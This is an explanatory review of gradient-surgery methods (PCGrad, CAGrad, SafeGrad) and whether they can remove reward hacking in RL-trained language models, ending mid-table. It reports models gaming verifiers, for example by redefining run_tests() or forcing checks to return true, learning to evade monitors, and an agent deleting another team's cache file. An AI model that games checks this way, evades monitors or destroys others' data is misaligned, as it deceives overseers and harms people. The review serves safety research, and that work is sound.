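# Can gradient surgery separate reward hacking from genuine task learning?

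## Reward hacking, gradients and projection

Gradient surgery is a family of methods for training neural networks that alter gradients before the network learns from them. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A gradient is the direction in parameter space that changes a given objective fastest, and training takes many small steps along such directions. Researchers devised gradient surgery for multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once and a step that helps one task may harm another. The methods compare the tasks' gradients and remove the parts that conflict.

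In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers, and a score called the reward determines which answers become more likely. Reward hacking occurs when the model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended task. One training run can teach a model both to solve the task and to hack the reward. If these two lessons push the parameters in different directions, some form of gradient surgery might keep the first and remove the second. Whether this works depends partly on the geometry of those directions and, more awkwardly, on knowing which answers are hacks.

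### The reward and the task

Developers can seldom score exactly what they want. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which training should maximize but nobody can compute, from the proxy reward, the imperfect substitute used in its place. The proxy often comes from a verifier, an automatic check such as a test suite or an answer key. True performance is success at the intended task, measured where exploiting the proxy's flaw gives no advantage.

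Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medium and hard programming exercises. An answer earned 3.0 points if its code passed the tests and 0.5 if it compiled. However, an answer could bypass the tests by redefining a function called `run_tests()`, and so collect the points without solving the exercise. Such an answer is a hack, while an answer whose code really solves the exercise is a genuine solution. The model started using the trick during training, without being prompted towards it or shown examples. To measure true performance, the researchers closed the loophole and counted how often the model's code passed every test.

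The model had an incentive to hack. Around the time hacking began, honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time and so earned about 1.05 points from the tests on average, while a working hack always earned 3.0.

Other environments have the same weakness in different places. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the task is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on given numbers, but the model can make the checking function return "true" whether or not the arithmetic is correct. A hack can also produce a correct result. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training its own model, describes agents that had to fix a bug in a software project and instead downloaded a published version that already contained the fix. The tests passed and the code presumably worked, but the agents hadn't fixed the bug themselves.

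Current models still cheat, though how often varies widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. The shares ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news report on the launch. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The error bars are wide (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), and tests of finished models don't show where the models learned to cheat. The wording of a task probably matters too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*,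 ran agents from six frontier models and found that 33% cheated in the first round when the instructions promised to accept any work that passed the visible tests.

### From rewards to an update

Wong and colleagues trained their model with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement learning method for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in their experiments, and the verifier scores each one. GRPO then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely, in proportion to the difference.

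Every answer has its own gradient here: the direction in parameter space that most quickly raises the (log) probability of producing exactly that answer. Ackermann and colleagues use a simplified variant of GRPO in which the update for one prompt is

update = (1/N) × Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) × gᵢ

where N is the number of answers, Rᵢ the reward of answer i, R̄ the average reward of the group and gᵢ the gradient for answer i. The original version also normalizes the terms and adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The part that comes from the reward is still a weighted sum, with one vector for each answer.

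Suppose 16 answers to a problem include four genuine solutions, four hacks and eight failures, and the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The average is 0.5, so all eight passing answers get a weight of +0.5 and all eight failures get −0.5. A hack therefore counts as much as a solution. On a harder problem, where the group contains one hack and 15 failures, the average is 1/16. The hack gets a weight of 15/16 and each failure gets −1/16, so the update directly reinforces only the hack. This arithmetic fits Wong and colleagues' finding that including easier problems in training can reduce hacking, although it is surely not the whole explanation.

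Because the update is a sum, one could in principle change or delete some of its terms before adding them up. Gradient surgery needs separate terms like these to work on. Training software normally adds them as it goes, and keeping them apart takes extra computation and memory.

### Comparing two gradients

The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of objectives 1 and 2, meaning the directions that improve each objective most quickly. A small step of size η along g₁ changes objective 2 by about η × (g₁ · g₂). The step therefore improves both objectives if the dot product is positive, but improves objective 1 and worsens objective 2 if it is negative.

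Long vectors have large dot products whatever their angle, so for comparisons it is usual to divide by the two lengths:

cosine similarity = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ × ‖g₂‖)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction), and it is 0 when the vectors are orthogonal (at right angles). In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative. Their method, PCGrad, is the original gradient surgery and acts on exactly those pairs.

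The cut itself is a projection. To remove from g₁ its component along g₂, compute

g₁′ = g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / ‖g₂‖²] × g₂

Take g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6. Both vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is also −0.6 and the gradients conflict. The projection gives

g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

and the dot product of this with g₂ is −0.384 + 0.384 = 0. To a first approximation, a step along g₁′ leaves objective 2 alone.

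This slows progress on objective 1. The new vector has a dot product of 0.64 with the old g₁, so objective 1 now improves at 64% of its former rate for the same step size η. In general, the remaining fraction of the rate is 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity. A mild conflict of −0.1 reduces progress by 1%, and a severe one of −0.9 reduces it by 81%.

Two variations matter for reward hacking. The first removes a whole subspace instead of a single direction, by describing the subspace with orthogonal unit vectors and subtracting the gradient's component along each. The reverse is also possible, keeping only the component inside a trusted subspace. The second variation applies the formula when the dot product is positive. Removing the shared component then stops a step along g₁ from *helping* objective 2, which is useful if objective 2 is hacking. How much genuine learning survives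 depends on how much it overlaps with hacking.

### The missing labels

All of this assumes that there are two gradients and that somebody knows which is which. Both assumptions hold in multitask learning. In the setup of Yu and colleagues, every training example includes a code for its task, and the software sorts each batch by task and computes one gradient per task. Researchers in multitask learning also want to keep both gradients, so they don't have to identify one as bad.

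Reinforcement learning with a verifier uses a single reward for both hacks and genuine solutions. In the group of 16 above, eight answers passed with identical scores, so the scores don't separate the four hacks from the four solutions. There are 256 ways to sort eight answers into the two kinds, and each produces its own candidate for "the hack gradient". The two gradients can't be recovered from their sum either. The conflicting vectors g₁ and g₂ of the example add up to (0.4, 0.8), but so do (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.8), which are orthogonal and would need no surgery.

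Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a detailed record of training does not, in general, reveal the hacks. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the setting described here.) They define a hack as an incorrect answer that the verifier accepts. The record they consider includes every prompt, answer and verdict, plus the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients throughout training.

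Suppose two cases have the same verifier, starting model and training procedure, but every accepted answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both cases, so the training records have the same distribution. A detector that relies on these records will therefore raise false alarms in the first case as often as it detects hacking in the second. Knowing that hacks exist is not enough to identify them. For any rule that sorts accepted answers into right and wrong, and any accepted answer, some assignment of correctness fits the record and makes the rule err on that answer with probability at least one half.

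Their third result bears most directly on gradient surgery. No correction to the update that is computed from the record alone can be guaranteed to make hacks less likely without also making correct answers less likely. This would include any projection whose directions come only from the record. If hacks and correct answers swapped roles, the record would look the same, so a correction that had suppressed only hacks would now suppress only correct answers.

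These worst-case theorems cover every assignment of right and wrong that is consistent with the verifier, including absurd ones. A programmer who reads an answer that redefines `run_tests()` can immediately recognize it as a hack, because they know what tests are for. So the theorems don't make surgery hopeless, but they do mean that the information has to come from outside the reward: from people who check a sample of the answers, a collection of trusted examples, a monitor (a separate classifier that flags likely hacks), or an assumption about what the gradients of hacks look like. Each of these can be wrong, and the errors can change during training. Wong and colleagues found that models can learn to evade monitors that were highly accurate beforehand.

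### Small steps and optimizers

Even with perfect labels, projection removes only the first-order effect of a step on objective 2, which is the part the dot product measures. The step can still change objective 2 through terms that grow with the square of the step size and depend on curvature, meaning how quickly g₂ changes as the parameters move.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose objective 2 also curves downward with curvature 1 in every direction. A step of size 0.1 along the original g₁ then lowers objective 2 by 0.065, and the same step along the projected g₁′ lowers it by 0.0032, so surgery prevents 95% of the decrease. With a step of size 1, the decreases are 1.1 and 0.32, and surgery prevents only 71%.

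*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well the first-order picture holds in real language models. The paper uses projection in safety training to keep chat models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its first-order formula predicts how an update shifts a model's preference for refusing over helping. Across three models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.24 to 0.37, so the formula has some predictive value but is far from a guarantee.

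The optimizer causes separate trouble. An optimizer is the rule that converts a gradient into an actual change of the parameters. Plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a constant, so right angles survive. Adam, a very common choice for language models, does not work that way: it maintains a separate step size for each parameter, smaller where recent gradients were large. As *Faster Adaptive Optimization via Expected Gradient Outer Product Reparameterization* (2025) points out, this makes Adam and its relatives sensitive to the choice of axes. Stretch each coordinate by its own factor, and two orthogonal vectors will usually stop being orthogonal. If Adam halves the second coordinate of (0.64, 0.48), the result is (0.64, 0.24), whose dot product with g₂ is −0.192. About a third of the original conflict is back. (Had Adam halved the first coordinate instead, the dot product would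 be +0.192, so the error can go either way.)

Researchers in continual learning, who train a network on new tasks in sequence while trying to preserve the old ones, encountered this problem earlier. *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) reports that when agents learned a series of games, passing projected gradients to Adam brought back the forgetting that projection was meant to prevent. The solution was to project the step after Adam had computed it. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) reports that with projection before Adam, 69% of the final change in the weights leaked into the protected directions. Projecting Adam's step instead eliminated the leak, and loss on held-out data rose by 0.13 rather than 0.72.

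Chen and colleagues found much less leakage, between 3.6% and 4.7%, with the Adam variant AdamW. The two results are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues measured single gradients after rescaling, while the other figure covers the accumulated change over a whole run. They also protected only a few dominant directions, which a rescaled vector is probably less likely to stray into. The amount of leakage seems to depend on the setup, so it has to be measured each time. PCGrad is open to the same problem because Yu and colleagues pass their projected gradients straight to the optimizer, including Adam. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), which compares projection before and after Adam, notes that a gradient passing an orthogonality check before Adam does not guarantee that Adam's step will be orthogonal.

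## Gradient surgery in multitask learning and its disputed record

Multitask learning should be the easiest case for gradient surgery, since every training example has a task label. But researchers disagree about whether PCGrad achieves anything that ordinary training can't match with some tuning. They disagree partly about experiments and partly about what the projection does to an update. The second question matters for reward hacking because PCGrad never reduces the weight of any gradient it combines.

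### How PCGrad builds an update

For each batch of training data, Yu and colleagues compute one gradient per task and keep an untouched copy of each. PCGrad then processes the tasks one at a time. For task 1, it visits the other tasks in random order and does the following at each:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between task 1's working gradient and the other task's original gradient.
2. If the similarity is negative, remove from the working gradient its component along the other gradient (the projection from the previous section).
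3. If the similarity is zero or positive, change nothing.

Once PCGrad has processed every task's gradient, it adds up the resulting gradients and passes the sum to the optimizer. The method has no settings of its own to tune, and it applies only to the parameters that the tasks share. Because it leaves gradients unchanged when they don't conflict, training on one task can still improve performance on related tasks. A rival method that pushes all cosine similarities towards zero did much worse in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

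For the conflicting pair from the previous section, g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), projection turned g₁ into (0.64, 0.48). PCGrad also turns g₂ into (0, 0.8), and the results add up to (0.64, 1.28). This vector points in the same direction as the plain sum of the original gradients, (0.4, 0.8), but is 1.6 times as long. Whenever two conflicting gradients have equal length, PCGrad only lengthens the step along their plain sum.

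PCGrad is useful when the gradients differ in length. Tripling g₂ to (−1.8, 2.4) makes the plain sum (−0.8, 2.4). The dot product of this sum with g₁ is −0.8, so a small step along it harms objective 1. PCGrad produces (0.64, 2.88), whose dot product with g₁ is +0.64. Objective 2 still improves, but at 80% of its rate under the plain sum.

With three or more tasks, the order of the projections matters. For example, three gradients of length 1 spaced 120 degrees apart have pairwise dot products of −0.5. If PCGrad projects task 1's gradient off task 2's and then off task 3's, the result has a dot product of −0.375 with task 2's gradient, because the second projection restores most of the first conflict. In the opposite order, the result conflicts with task 3's gradient instead. Shuffling the order spreads this disadvantage over the tasks but also makes the update random.

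### When conflict does damage

Conflicting gradients are not harmful in themselves. The plain sum of the gradients gives the direction that reduces the total loss (the summed error of all tasks) fastest, even when they conflict. Yu and colleagues argue that the harm comes from a "tragic triad", in which the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the curvature is high. The longer gradient dominates the sum, so the step mostly improves that task. High curvature means that the dominant task gains less than its gradient predicts and the other task loses more.

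To state this exactly, they measure how similar two gradients are in length:

Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²)

Φ is 1 when the two gradients have equal lengths and approaches 0 as one becomes much longer than the other. For two tasks, they prove that one PCGrad step reaches a total loss at least as low as one plain step if the cosine similarity is at most −Φ, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. The unequal pair above just meets the first condition, because its lengths of 1 and 3 give Φ = 0.6 and its cosine similarity is −0.6.

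The theorem requires a step size of at least 2/ℓ, where ℓ is a lower bound on the curvature along the plain sum of the task gradients. A plain step of that size overshoots and doesn't lower the total loss. The theorem shows PCGrad doing better only where the learning rate is too high for the plain sum to make progress. This can happen in practice, but lowering the learning rate is another remedy.

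There is fairly little evidence that real networks meet these conditions. Yu and colleagues followed the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a target and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and increased. When the gradients conflicted, they usually met the requirement on cosine similarity until the network began to learn the second task.

The results that made the method popular were much broader. On CIFAR-100, an image classification benchmark that the researchers split into 20 tasks, one shared network with PCGrad reached 71% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for separately trained networks. Adding PCGrad to a specialised multitask architecture raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with three vision tasks, a network with PCGrad scored best on eight of nine measures.

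The largest gains came in reinforcement learning, on a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks called Meta-World. With PCGrad, a single agent learned all ten tasks in the smaller version and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. The same algorithm without PCGrad learned fewer than half of the tasks in each version. Separate agents for each task eventually matched PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples on the ten tasks and 15 million more on the 50.

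### Where the method stops

Yu and colleagues also prove a convergence result for two tasks with convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. If the step size is at most 1/L, where L bounds how quickly the total gradient can change, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the total loss or to a point where the two gradients have a cosine similarity of exactly −1. The core of the proof is a bound on each step taken under conflict. Such a step lowers the total loss by at least

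½ × t × (1 − cos²φ) × ‖g₁ + g₂‖²

where t is the step size and φ the angle between the gradients. The guaranteed progress disappears when the gradients are exactly opposed, because each projection then removes the whole gradient. With g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 0), the plain sum is (−2, 0) and training continues. PCGrad gets two zero vectors and stops.

A point where the gradients are exactly opposed is typically Pareto-optimal, at least for convex losses, meaning that no task can improve without another getting worse. But Pareto-optimal points can divide the losses between tasks differently, and where training starts can determine which one PCGrad reaches. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two tasks with losses θ² and 9(θ − 1)². Every value of θ between 0 and 1 is Pareto-optimal, and the total loss is lowest, at 0.9, when θ = 0.9. If training starts below 0 and takes very small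 steps, PCGrad halts just after passing 0, at a total loss of about 9. If it starts above 1, it halts just below 1, at a total loss of about 1.

Yu and colleagues reply that real training uses random batches, whose gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed. They are probably right about the exact stopping point, but they acknowledge that the same bound means progress can be slow nearby. They report no such slowdown in their experiments.

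Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, make this arbitrariness their main complaint. PCGrad manipulates the gradients without regard to the average loss that training is supposed to minimize, and so it can end at any Pareto-optimal point. Their alternative, CAGrad, starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks for a better update d nearby:

choose d to maximize the smallest of the dot products gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

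The task with the smallest dot product is the one the update helps least, so CAGrad improves the worst-off task as much as it can while keeping the update close to the average gradient. The constant c sets how far the update may be from that average. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent. For any c below 1, d has a positive component along g₀, and Liu and colleagues prove that training converges to a stationary point of the average loss (for convex losses, its minimum).

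For the unequal pair above, g₀ is (−0.4, 1.2). With c = 0.5, CAGrad chooses approximately (0.23, 1.2), which turns the update just enough to help both tasks. Unlike PCGrad, CAGrad still follows the average when the gradients are exactly opposed.

In a two-parameter example with five starting points, ordinary gradient descent got stuck twice. PCGrad never did, but it finished in different places depending on where it started. On the ten Meta-World tasks, CAGrad succeeded 83% of the time, PCGrad 72% and the plain shared agent 49%. On the 50 tasks, the figures were 52%, 50% and 36%. PCGrad's scores here are well below those that Yu and colleagues reported on the same benchmark, which suggests that details of the training setup matter at least as much as the choice between these methods. (Liu and colleagues mention in passing that g₀ could be the gradient of some other objective chosen by the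 user. They leave that for future work.)

### The case for a plain sum

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) took the suspicion about setups further in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*. They suspected that earlier papers had given too little care to the baseline they call "unitary scalarization", which adds up the task losses with equal weights and trains on the total. They ran it through the same pipeline as PCGrad and several other specialised methods, though not CAGrad. Each method could use standard single-task techniques such as dropout, weight penalties and early stopping. For the image tasks, they chose models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results.

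The image benchmarks were Multi-MNIST (two tasks, ten runs per method), the face dataset CelebA (40 tasks, three runs) and the street-scene dataset Cityscapes. No method clearly beat the plain sum of the task losses on any of them, and the confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

Meta-World was the more important test, because PCGrad had its most impressive results there. Kurin and colleagues stabilized the baseline with a larger store of past experience, a weight penalty and a different way of normalizing rewards across tasks. With these changes, the plain sum of the task losses performed about as well as PCGrad on the ten tasks. On the 50 tasks, PCGrad's average was slightly but not significantly higher. Kurin and colleagues believe the earlier baseline did badly because it lacked reward normalization.

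The plain sum is also much cheaper, since it needs only one gradient computation for all tasks together. On CelebA, PCGrad took about 35 times as long per pass through the data. On the 50 robot tasks, a plain run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run more than a week. (On Cityscapes the difference was only about 30%.)

Kurin and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the tie. They prove that PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by a number and adding up the results. For two conflicting tasks, the multiplier of g₁ is

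1 − cos φ × ‖g₂‖ / ‖g₁‖

and the multiplier of g₂ has the same form with the lengths swapped. In the unequal example, the multipliers are 2.8 for the short gradient and 1.2 for the long one, and 2.8 × (1, 0) + 1.2 × (−1.8, 2.4) does equal (0.64, 2.88). With more than two tasks, the multipliers also depend on the random order of the projections. PCGrad then resembles random loss weighting, a method that simply draws new task weights at random in each step. Such noise is known to reduce overfitting, and so is stopping short of the minimum, which PCGrad can also do.

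An experiment on CelebA fits this account. Without dropout or weight penalties, the specialised methods delayed overfitting in much the same way as a weight penalty would. Training on the plain sum of the task losses reduced training loss without difficulty and only needed to be stopped earlier. This is evidence against the idea that conflict was blocking the optimizer, at least on this dataset. The direction of the update can still matter under this account. Changing the task weights usually changes the direction of the summed gradient, and Yu and colleagues found that adjusting only the length of the update worked much worse than full PCGrad.

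Neither group discusses what the equivalence implies for reward hacking. The multipliers are never below 1, so PCGrad always keeps at least the full weight of every gradient. Even if someone could label hacks and genuine solutions perfectly and gave PCGrad their gradients as two separate tasks, it would reinforce both. When the gradients conflicted, it would give the larger multiplier to the shorter one, which could well be the hack gradient while hacks are still rare. Projection can suppress hacking only if it removes the hack gradient's direction from the update and the hack gradient itself is never added to the sum.

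### Replications and replies

Kurin and colleagues describe a similar argument in a concurrent review by Xin and colleagues, that a weighted sum of losses can match the specialised methods if one tunes the weights. Kurin and colleagues don't rule out settings in which the plain sum does worse, and they note that more tuning might help some of the methods they tested.

Later work found a possible example of such a setting. In *Task Weighting through Gradient Projection for Multitask Learning*, Bohn, Freeman and colleagues (2024) trained a driving model to detect objects and map the road from camera images. Ordinary joint training did not consistently outperform separate models. PCGrad helped considerably, and detection became better than in a model trained for detection alone. Kurin and colleagues would presumably ask how thoroughly ordinary joint training had been tuned.

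Bohn and colleagues focused on another weakness of PCGrad, its equal treatment of all tasks. At each step, their variant keeps one task's gradient intact and removes the component that conflicts with it from the other tasks' gradients. A probability distribution determines how often each task is protected, for example by favouring tasks with high losses. The priorities have no effect when the gradients agree. Compared with plain PCGrad, the variant raised the detection score by up to 4.6% and the mapping score by up to 3.2%, with smaller gains on CelebA. To apply it to reward hacking, somebody would have to supply the priorities, either by hand or through a rule.

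PCGrad has outperformed ordinary training on the plain sum of task losses in several independent studies, but on some standard benchmarks its advantage disappeared once someone improved that baseline. It seems fair to treat any reported gain as provisional until comparable effort has gone into improving the baseline.

### Language models trained on several domains

The same questions now arise in reinforcement learning for language models, where developers want one model to do mathematics, hold conversations and follow instructions. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with a variant of GRPO. They rewarded mathematics answers for matching the answer key, scored chat answers with a separate reward model, and rewarded instruction-following answers according to the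 fraction of constraints satisfied. They found that the mathematics and chat gradients conflicted frequently, and that the conflicts varied considerably in severity across the network.

Plain PCGrad ignores these differences because it tests for conflict across the whole model at once. The dot product of two gradients is the sum of the dot products in each part of the model. If one part contributes −3 and another +2, the total is −1, and PCGrad alters the gradients in both parts even though only the first has a conflict. If they contribute −2 and +3, the total is +1, and PCGrad leaves the conflict in the first part uncorrected. Modular Gradient Surgery splits the model into modules, such as the attention block of each layer, and runs PCGrad separately in each.

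The table gives average scores over tests of mathematics, chat, instruction following and general knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and training domains | Simple mixing | Plain PCGrad | Modular Gradient Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, all three domains | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen, all three domains | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

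Cai and colleagues emphasize gains over simple mixing of 4.3 points for Llama and 4.5 for Qwen when training on only mathematics and chat. Plain PCGrad achieves nearly all of the gain. The modular version adds 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, which probably means little without error bars. With three domains, the modular version leads plain PCGrad by 2.3 points on Llama. On Qwen, plain PCGrad falls below simple mixing, and the modular version beats simple mixing by only 0.4 points.

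The averages also hide different trade-offs between domains. With two domains on Llama, plain PCGrad improved both mathematics (from 34.1 to 37.3) and chat (from 23.4 to 28.5). The modular version raised chat further, to 32.8, but lowered mathematics to 33.5, slightly below simple mixing. The two methods' averages are almost identical, and neither method was set to favor a particular domain.

Cai and colleagues varied the share of mathematics in the baseline's data from 10% to 90%, and even the run with 90% mathematics did worse than a model trained on mathematics alone. This partly addresses the criticism from Kurin and colleagues, although changing the mix of data is not the same as tuning regularization.

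The time and memory that gradient surgery needs depend heavily on the implementation. PCGrad has to hold one full gradient per domain. Cai and colleagues divided the gradients among many processors, and the projections took about 163 seconds of a 30-hour run. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*, wanted to use PCGrad as a baseline on Qwen models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with four domains, but ran out of memory. Their method avoids storing the gradients by updating the model on one domain after another in random order, so each gradient reflects the updates made for the domains before it. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the average score from 56.6 to 59.6 and increased training time from 17.8 to 18.6 hours.

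In all these experiments, the researchers knew every prompt's domain in advance. Hacks and genuine solutions are responses to the same prompts, so sorting by domain would leave them in the same gradient.

### Rewards that arrive separately

A single answer can also earn several rewards, such as one for being correct and one for being short. Because these rewards are separate numbers, developers could compute a gradient for each and apply surgery, but they usually add the rewards together.

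In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Short correct answers were possible, so the two rewards were at least partly compatible. When the rewards were added together, the model learned to write only an answer template containing a guess, with an average length of nine tokens. Its pass@4, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts, was 0.220, compared with 0.634 when it was trained on correctness alone.

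A second experiment replaced the brevity reward with a reward for any negative final answer, which imitates a flaw in a grader. Only about 5% of the problems had negative solutions. The model soon gave negative answers to almost every problem, and its pass@4 fell to 0.041, below the 0.076 it had before training.

They attribute this to one reward being easier to get than the other. In a simplified model, training selects among guessing briefly, attempting an honest solution and doing neither. In one of the paper's settings, a brief guess always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, for an average total of 1.1. An honest attempt is correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time, for an average of 1.01, which is 0.09 less than the guess earns.

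The theorem extends this to every symmetric rule for combining the two rewards, meaning one that gives the same credit for correctness alone as for brevity alone. The rule must also give more credit for satisfying one reward than for satisfying neither, and at least as much for satisfying both as for satisfying one. If the honest attempt sometimes fails and the two rewards don't always coincide, an idealized version of GRPO converges to brief guessing from any starting point. Correctness can rise before it collapses. In one of the paper's examples, the model starts with 45% honest attempts and 5% guesses, and honest attempts increase at first, so a developer who looked only at early training would see nothing wrong.

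Giving brevity a smaller weight is an unreliable fix. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for a negative answer, Qwen3-4B kept a pass@4 of 0.616, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B still collapsed to 0.040. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. If no answer in a group is correct, the only rewards are 0 and 0.1, and the division makes this gap count as much as a gap between 0 and 1. The low weight therefore has no effect on problems the model can't yet solve.

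Li and colleagues' Trust-Anchored Gating makes the rule asymmetric: it chooses one reward as the anchor and grants the others only when an answer satisfies the anchor. In their experiments, a wrong answer earned 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. Trained this way, Qwen3-4B reached a pass@4 of 0.581, and its answers were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Rewarding brevity still lowered pass@4 by about five percentage points. With the negative-answer reward, gating barely lowered pass@4 (0.632 against 0.634).

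The method can also choose the anchor automatically. It briefly trains a separate copy of the model on each reward and picks the reward that changes the model's behaviour least, on the theory that easily exploited rewards cause large shifts. This procedure picked correctness in every case Li and colleagues tested, but they concede that a small shift doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants. A hack that passes the correctness check also satisfies the anchor and collects the full reward.

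The theorem covers rules that merge the rewards into a single number before computing the update. It does not cover PCGrad, which computes a gradient for each reward and then merges the gradients, and Li and colleagues did not include PCGrad in their experiments. But PCGrad is also symmetric. Swapping the correctness and brevity gradients does not change the update, and the method does not designate either one as the objective to protect.

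In the simplified model, once the third option has died out, training can only shift probability between guessing and honest attempts, so the correctness and brevity gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Because PCGrad treats the two symmetrically, with exact gradients it would cancel both and stop, whether the model was 90% honest or 90% guessing at that moment. Sampling noise would keep a real model moving, but PCGrad would not steer it towards correctness. That requires one-sided surgery, which removes the conflicting part of the brevity gradient and leaves the correctness gradient unchanged.

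## Removing the part of an update that opposes safety training

One-sided surgery requires someone to choose which gradient to protect. The choice is easy when a company lets customers fine-tune its model, which means training it further on their own examples. If a few of those examples answer harmful requests, the model can stop refusing such requests. The company wants the model to learn the customer's task and keep refusing. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts PCGrad to this problem and is the most direct transfer of gradient surgery to unwanted behaviour in language models. The training is supervised, so the model learns to imitate the answers in a dataset and there is no reward to hack.

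### Protecting one gradient

SafeGrad needs a small trusted dataset, which in the main experiments contained 100 examples, typically harmful requests paired with refusals. At each training step, SafeGrad computes a user gradient u from a batch of the customer's data and a safety gradient s from a batch of trusted examples. If their dot product is negative, it subtracts the component of u that lies along s. Otherwise, it leaves u unchanged. The update is u′ + ρ × s, where u′ is the resulting user gradient and ρ is the weight of the safety objective (1 by default). PCGrad would also subtract the component of s that lies along u, but SafeGrad never alters s.

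In the conflicting pair from the earlier sections, the user gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient s is (−0.6, 0.8). Projection turns the user gradient into (0.64, 0.48), and adding s gives (0.04, 1.28). The dot product of this update with s is 1, so safety improves as fast as it would if the model trained on safety alone. Under the plain sum, it would improve at 40% of that rate. The customer's task improves at only 4% of the rate it would if the model trained on that task alone, compared with 40% under the plain sum and 64% under PCGrad.

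The update (0.04, 1.28) also equals u + 1.6 × s. Whenever the gradients conflict, SafeGrad in effect keeps the whole user gradient and raises the weight of the safety gradient from ρ to

ρ + |cos φ| × ‖u‖ / ‖s‖

The harmful examples therefore keep their full weight. SafeGrad adds just enough safety training to cancel the user data's effect on the safety objective, to a first approximation. The model still learns anything the harmful examples teach that the safety objective doesn't measure.

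Yi and colleagues' safety loss trains the model to match the original model's predictions on the trusted prompts. At every position in a response, a language model gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average KL divergence between the original model's probabilities and the current model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. The usual safety loss would train the model to reproduce the written refusals, which provide one correct token at each position instead of a whole distribution to match.

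The two models are identical when fine-tuning begins, so this loss and its gradient are both zero. The safety gradient becomes nonzero only once the model has drifted, and it then points back towards the original behaviour.

### Small conflicts and large effects

Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the user and safety gradients for different shares of harmful examples in the user data. It was 0.02 with no harmful examples, −0.05 at 25%, −0.09 at 50%, −0.13 at 75% and −0.16 at 100%. The negative values indicate mild conflicts. At −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5% as long as the user gradient, which slows progress on the user objective by 0.25%.

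The effect on behaviour was far larger. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on 1,000 examples, a mix of harmful answers and film reviews to classify as positive or negative (the SST-2 task). They trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and kept the original weights fixed. They then gave the model 1,000 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that a separate safety classifier flagged as unsafe.

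| Harmful share of user data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9 | 51.0 | 53.0 | 54.1 | 53.8 |
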